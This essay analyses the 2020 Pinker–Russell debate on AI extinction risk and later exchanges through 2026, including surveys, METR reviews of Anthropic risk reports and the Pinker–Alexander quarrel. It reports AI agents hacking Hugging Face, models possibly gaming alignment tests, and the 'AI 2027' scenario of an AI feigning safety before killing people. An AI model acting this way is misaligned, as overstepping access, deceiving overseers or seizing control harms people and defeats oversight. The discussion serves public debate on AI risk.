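Neither Pinker nor Russell put a number on the risk, and the experts who have done so disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99%, while Yann LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero. Field also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey in which the median answer was 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. These are guesses, and being good at machine learning doesn't make someone good at predicting catastrophes. But the survey figures are far higher than the infinitesimal chances Pinker had in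 mind.

Field ran a survey to find out what lay behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but Pinker and Russell tended to argue in the debate as if nobody held both. Only 17% of respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

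Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Omohundro's point about subgoals, or had only heard of it. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them.

His evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Scepticism may also explain the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the subject implausible has little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Readers rated Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed what people believed. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one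 would expect reading a good argument to make more difference.

About 10% of the people surveyed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. The survey suggests that concern about catastrophe is common among AI experts, but 77% is not a precise estimate of how many share it.

### Two lessons from nuclear power

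Both men thought that much of the world had lost something by not adopting nuclear power as France did. Pinker blamed fear, and said that Three Mile Island killed no one, that people at Fukushima died because of a botched evacuation and not the nuclear accident, and that Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. Russell blamed the accidents, and said that Chernobyl had shrunk the nuclear industry by a factor of ten or more "because we didn't pay enough attention to the risks". He thought Fukushima was even more telling, because nobody could call Japan's engineers unsophisticated or careless about safety.

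Both men oversimplified. Pinker's comparison for Chernobyl depends on how many later cancers are attributed to the radiation and how many deaths to polluted air, and estimates of both vary widely. The evacuation deaths at Fukushima still resulted from the accident, because nobody would have had to leave the area if the reactors had been safe. Russell's factor of ten cannot describe the industry's output, because the world's reactors produce more electricity now than they did in 1986.

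The history supports Russell a little better. Much of the fear that Pinker regrets followed real accidents, and engineers who had prevented them would have done the industry a great service. Pinker's other example, genetically modified crops, supports his argument better. He said governments overregulated or banned a useful technology out of worst-case fears, and he mentioned no accident that had caused those fears.

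Still, this is mainly an argument against alarming the public, and researchers can look for dangers without doing that. Russell described engineers asking what would happen if the molten sodium in a reactor's pipes touched the water on the turbine side. He thought a culture of safety consisted of such questions, and compared refusing to ask them to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl insisting that nothing bad was happening. He also pointed out that biologists worked on safeguards against new diseases when they invented synthetic biology. Pinker favoured anticipating failures, but he did not accept that stories about human extinction were part of ordinary engineering, and he thought the word "existential" was unhelpful in discussions of safety.

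### Where the researchers would come from

Pinker's last complaint was that "we are misallocating our worry budget". He wanted clever people to work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease, which nobody doubts are real. He recalled that people in the 1970s worried about running out of petroleum, when the real problem turned out to be too much of it. Russell said he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change.

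Pinker assumed that people who study AI risk would otherwise be working on one of these other problems. Some would, but much of the research requires skill in machine learning, and people with that skill might well be making AI more powerful instead. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to "underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton was about to join METR, so he was hardly neutral. But if he is right, AI companies are a more obvious place to find additional safety researchers than climate science.

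Since the debate, other critics have made the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline statistically significant. A larger experiment found no such drop.

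Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also find little support for the complaint. Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the debate.)

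The experiments tested the effects of reading five headlines, but Pinker's claim was about which careers people choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Pinker's claim about talent may be true, but these experiments neither support nor refute it.

### How long will the risk stay low?

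Recent assessments of actual models could give Pinker some support. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

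METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk that a model might automate research and development. METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do such research, but it thought the report itself had not shown this.

A machine that is safe because it can't do much loses that protection as it improves. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the conditions for rapid self-improvement had appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines might achieve it. Within a year, that claim looked less secure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already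 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

It is also hard to tell when the risk has stopped being low. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to do well on the tests. The lack of settled methods supports Pinker's complaint that people cannot calibrate such risks against what they know. But it also gives researchers a definite problem to work on, and waiting for clearer evidence of danger makes little sense if nobody can reliably collect it.

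Russell had counted on early warnings, and by 2026 there were some. In one incident Benton mentions, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra reports that after a series of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Russell had predicted this kind of response, but he expected "very strong restrictions" if people could not find a way to prevent the danger, and so far the companies were mostly restricting themselves.

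## How was the debate received, and what have the two argued since?

The episode drew very little written comment. The fullest response was a short summary in issue 104 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Rohin Shah, who wrote it in June 2020, was not a neutral judge, since he was then a PhD student at Russell's Berkeley centre.

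Shah noted that the two men agreed on a lot, including that people would probably notice and fix dangerous failures before AI drove humanity extinct. He thought they disagreed mainly on whether superintelligent AI was too far off to compete with climate change for attention, and on whether any AI researcher would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine with a single goal.

Shah "unsurprisingly" sided with Russell on both. He still found the conversation illuminating, especially about "the downsides of examples with simplistic goals". He was frustrated that Pinker didn't respond to the point about multiple goals, which seemed to him "a major crux", though he acknowledged that the two may have dropped the point by accident.

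That is slightly unfair to Pinker, who did reply that the risks shrink as mishaps become rarer. But he didn't address Russell's claim that a strong optimizer pushes variables missing from its objective to extreme values, so Shah was right that Pinker left the central argument unanswered.

Shah also made Pinker's scepticism sound more like a forecast than it was. Pinker did want researchers to work on more certain dangers, but he also doubted that "superintelligence" was a coherent concept. That doubt gives him less reason to worry as AI advances than someone who merely thinks superintelligence is far away, which may be why six years of rapid progress have changed his view so little.

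Two readers commented on the debate under the newsletter, and one accused Pinker of "sleight-of-hand". People who worry about AI often explain themselves through an imaginary dialogue, in which a beginner proposes a supposedly safe goal and an expert shows how it could go wrong. If a machine is told to make paperclips, it kills everyone. If it is told to make people happy, it drugs them by force. The dialogue continues with more complicated goals. The reader said Pinker took a couple of steps from this dialogue and presented them as what these people actually expect to happen.

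Russell had said much the same in the debate, and it is a fair criticism of Pinker's argument. The accusation of trickery is weaker, because Pinker said he had at first taken some of these stories for spoofs. He may simply have misunderstood them, and the people who told them bear some of the blame.

The other reader asked whether Pinker and Russell had recorded the episode before GPT-3 came out. Both had said that deep learning couldn't reason, manipulate symbols or learn from a few examples. The reader thought GPT-3 could already do all three "at a rudimentary level", and mentioned addition and anagrams.

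### Pinker on scaling, 2022

Pinker returned to the subject in June 2022 with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) grew out of emails among a larger group about whether ever larger successors to GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson writes that he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by its blunders.

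Pinker had not defined intelligence in his debate with Russell, but in this exchange he defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic, for example, is clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that people should expect better and better gadgets rather than one all-powerful mind.

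The definition helps explain a remark of Pinker's that had baffled Shah, that a machine pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Pinker explained that by attaining a goal he meant attaining several at once, since goals trade off against one another. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would fail that test. But in the same passage he said that goals themselves are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so a machine could pass the test with a long list of goals that omitted something people need. His definition therefore raises again the argument of Russell's that he had not answered.

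Aaronson replied that nobody needs a definition to see that superhuman intelligence is possible, because a machine that thought as well as Einstein, only much faster, would be superhuman in any sense that matters. This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't remove the other limit Pinker insists on, that knowledge of the world takes observation. Astronomers used the solar eclipse of 1919 to test Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, and a faster Einstein would also have had to wait for an eclipse.

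Most readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* admired Pinker but were disappointed in him. One loved his books and was "surprised and saddened" that after years of debate he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence (Omohundro's point about subgoals) or corrigibility (a machine's willingness to let people correct it). Another quoted his line about a tool that develops "an alpha-male lust for domination" and thought he had not understood the other side. Someone suggested he might never have come across the arguments.

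The podcast with Russell, which one commenter brought up, rules out that last explanation. Russell had explained Omohundro's argument to Pinker in person, yet two years later Pinker was still attacking the idea of a built-in desire for power. He may have thought the instrumental argument was too weak to need a separate answer, but if so, he should have told readers why.

Other readers sided with Pinker, but they were responding to his later statements, not the 2020 episode. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) is sympathetic and traces his position to his research on regular and irregular verbs. On this account, someone who spent years working out the mechanism behind the past tense will want to know how a superintelligence would work, and won't be satisfied with "more of the same" as an answer.

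### A chain of assumptions

In March 2023 Pinker discussed the question by email with the political commentator Richard Hanania, who had just written an article arguing that each gain in intelligence is worth less than the one before. If so, a machine far cleverer than people might still be unable to overpower them. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania calls Pinker one of the "smartest anti-doomers alive" and says that talking to him and to the economist Robin Hanson had changed his views quite a bit.

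Pinker was harsher in these emails than he had been with Russell. He wrote that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else. In his view, parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which try to reason carefully and do the most good with their money, had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of a galaxy full of simulated minds. He said they began with a couple of assumptions and added "one dubious assumption after another". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and commented that "my view is not far from his".

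Pinker is right that a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a disaster requires five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. People who find each step persuasive can easily overlook how much lower that is than 70%. But 17% is still far higher than the infinitesimal risks Pinker spoke of in 2020. To justify a figure that small, he would have to show that at least one step is very unlikely and that no other route leads to the same disaster.

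### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

Pinker wrote most extensively on the subject in the autumn of 2026, after Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman. On his old blog, Slate Star Codex, he had listed Russell among the researchers who were worried about AI. He issued the challenge on X on 20 September, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous".

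In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine Quillette, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate. He wrote that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and observers agreed that it was not edifying. He liked Alexander's enthusiasm for bets but thought people should bet on predictions they can check, not on how an audience votes. That would work for forecasts of what AI can do by a certain date, but not for human extinction, since nobody could collect on the bet.

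In the letter, Pinker praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologized for any offence, and said he had criticized ideas, not Alexander himself. But he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

Alexander's complaint about tone had some basis. Pinker's 2014 alpha-male remark and his 2023 complaint about a "bad epistemic habit" were about the people worried about AI as well as their arguments, though neither was a personal insult to Alexander.

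Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which was much less friendly. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", then went through Pinker's arguments in order. The first was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through clever humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

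Alexander replied that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. He expected progress to level off eventually, but he knew of no good argument that it would do so just short of human ability.

Alexander then listed times when Pinker had doubted that the models would improve. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could fail to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023, Pinker noted that a chatbot could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".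 Later models answered the trophy question correctly, and Alexander added that an unreleased OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

This is the most damaging part of the reply. Pinker had repeatedly treated a blunder as a sign of a deep limit, only for the next models to stop making it. Alexander overstates the case when he says Pinker thought it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent, since someone who doubts that progress will be exponential may still expect progress. Even so, Pinker's remarks would have given a reader in 2023 a poor idea of what was coming.

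Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

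The pattern among AI models doesn't prove that their skills share a common factor. Newer models have had more computing power, more data and better training, which could improve many separate skills at once, just as richer countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals. The pattern is therefore consistent with Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. If developers can improve most of the mechanisms together by spending more, whether they share a common factor hardly matters to anyone's safety.

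Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. A more intelligent model may need fewer experiments and choose better ones, but the experiments would still take time. Even if Alexander is right that AI will surpass people, he still needs an argument about goals, like Russell's, to show that it will harm them.

### Pinker's November essay

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a far longer piece, again in Quillette. He began with "AI 2027", a story published as a forecast. In the ending he quotes, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe, gives them cures for most diseases and ends poverty. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, finding people "too much of an impediment", it kills them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

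In 2020 a commenter accused Pinker of taking a teaching example literally. That complaint would not apply here, because Pinker was answering a scenario that serious forecasters had put forward as a possible future. But his old argument about dominance doesn't address this scenario, in which the AI kills people because they are in the way, not because it enjoys power or resents anyone. This is the danger Russell had described.

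Pinker was careless about the dates. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He then says that Alexander has given no date, but that *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now". A reader could easily take this as a forecast that humanity will end in 2027. *AI 2027* used that year as the most likely date for the arrival of very advanced AI, and its median estimates were later. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in 2030, and the scenario has another ending in which people slow AI development and survive.

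Hollis Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) summarizes the rest of the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who awards Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. Her Rand complains that Pinker and Alexander agree on more than they admit, since both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She also says that Alexander foresees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails, so their agreement may be limited.

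According to Robbins, Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause. This looks like a modest change, since Pinker said in 2020 that an AI without idiotic blunders needed no "extra safeguards". But the law already holds makers of cars and medicines liable in the same way. Liability should make companies more careful about ordinary accidents. It would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one and there might be no survivors to sue.

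Robbins also reports that Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point, since there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check them against. But calling a scenario preposterous also amounts to estimating its probability, at close to zero, and Pinker has no such record to check his estimate against either.

Pinker also argues, in Robbins's account, that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, so a machine that killed us would soon stop working. That is a good reason to doubt that any machine could do without people in the near future, but it would not protect us from a machine that waited until it could. In "AI 2027", the AI builds its factories and solar panels before it kills people. The story is hard to believe because machines have to take over mining, manufacturing and repair across the world within a few years. Pinker's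 argument that physical work is slow is a stronger objection to it than anything he has said about the nature of intelligence.

The quarrel also spread to whether machines can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern about machine suffering "depraved", and Alexander cited a pattern inside a model that seems to represent pain. The question has little bearing on extinction, since a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything.

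On 27 November Pinker made his case on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces the interview by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of extinction come from. Pinker had raised the first two questions with Russell six years earlier.

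### Russell turns to governments

Russell's basic argument, like Pinker's, has changed little, but he has taken it to a different audience. In 2021, on the Munk Debates podcast, he defended the claim that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. His opponent was Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had criticized *Human Compatible* in the New York Times. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense about what people value, which is close to what Pinker meant by "self-evidently unintelligent".

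After ChatGPT's release, Russell spent more time calling for rules on AI. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He argued for regulation before a US Senate subcommittee that July. In October 2025 he backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

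Russell's signatures don't show that he gave up his view that extinction was not "particularly plausible". The 2023 statement says that the risk deserves attention, not that it is high, and Russell already thought it deserved attention when he talked to Pinker. When he explained his support for the 2025 call, he described superintelligence as a technology that "according to its developers" has a significant chance of causing human extinction, but he did not give an estimate of his own.

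Russell has clearly come to favor stricter measures. In 2020 he mentioned severe restrictions only as something people would turn to if they could not make AI safe, but by 2025 he was asking for them. If governments refuse, he loses much of his reason for optimism, which was that people would heed early warnings.

Russell's views on timing are harder to read from these statements. His support for a halt suggests that he takes earlier dates seriously, since someone sure that superintelligence was seventy years away would have little reason to demand a halt now. But it doesn't show that he has abandoned the end of the century as his best guess, because he has always favoured preparing early. In *Human Compatible* he asked whether people who knew that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

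Pinker and Russell both said in 2020 that they would welcome another conversation, but they do not seem to have had one in public. Pinker's reasons for turning Alexander down would not rule out another conversation with Russell. He objected to audience votes and put-downs, and the podcast with Russell had neither.
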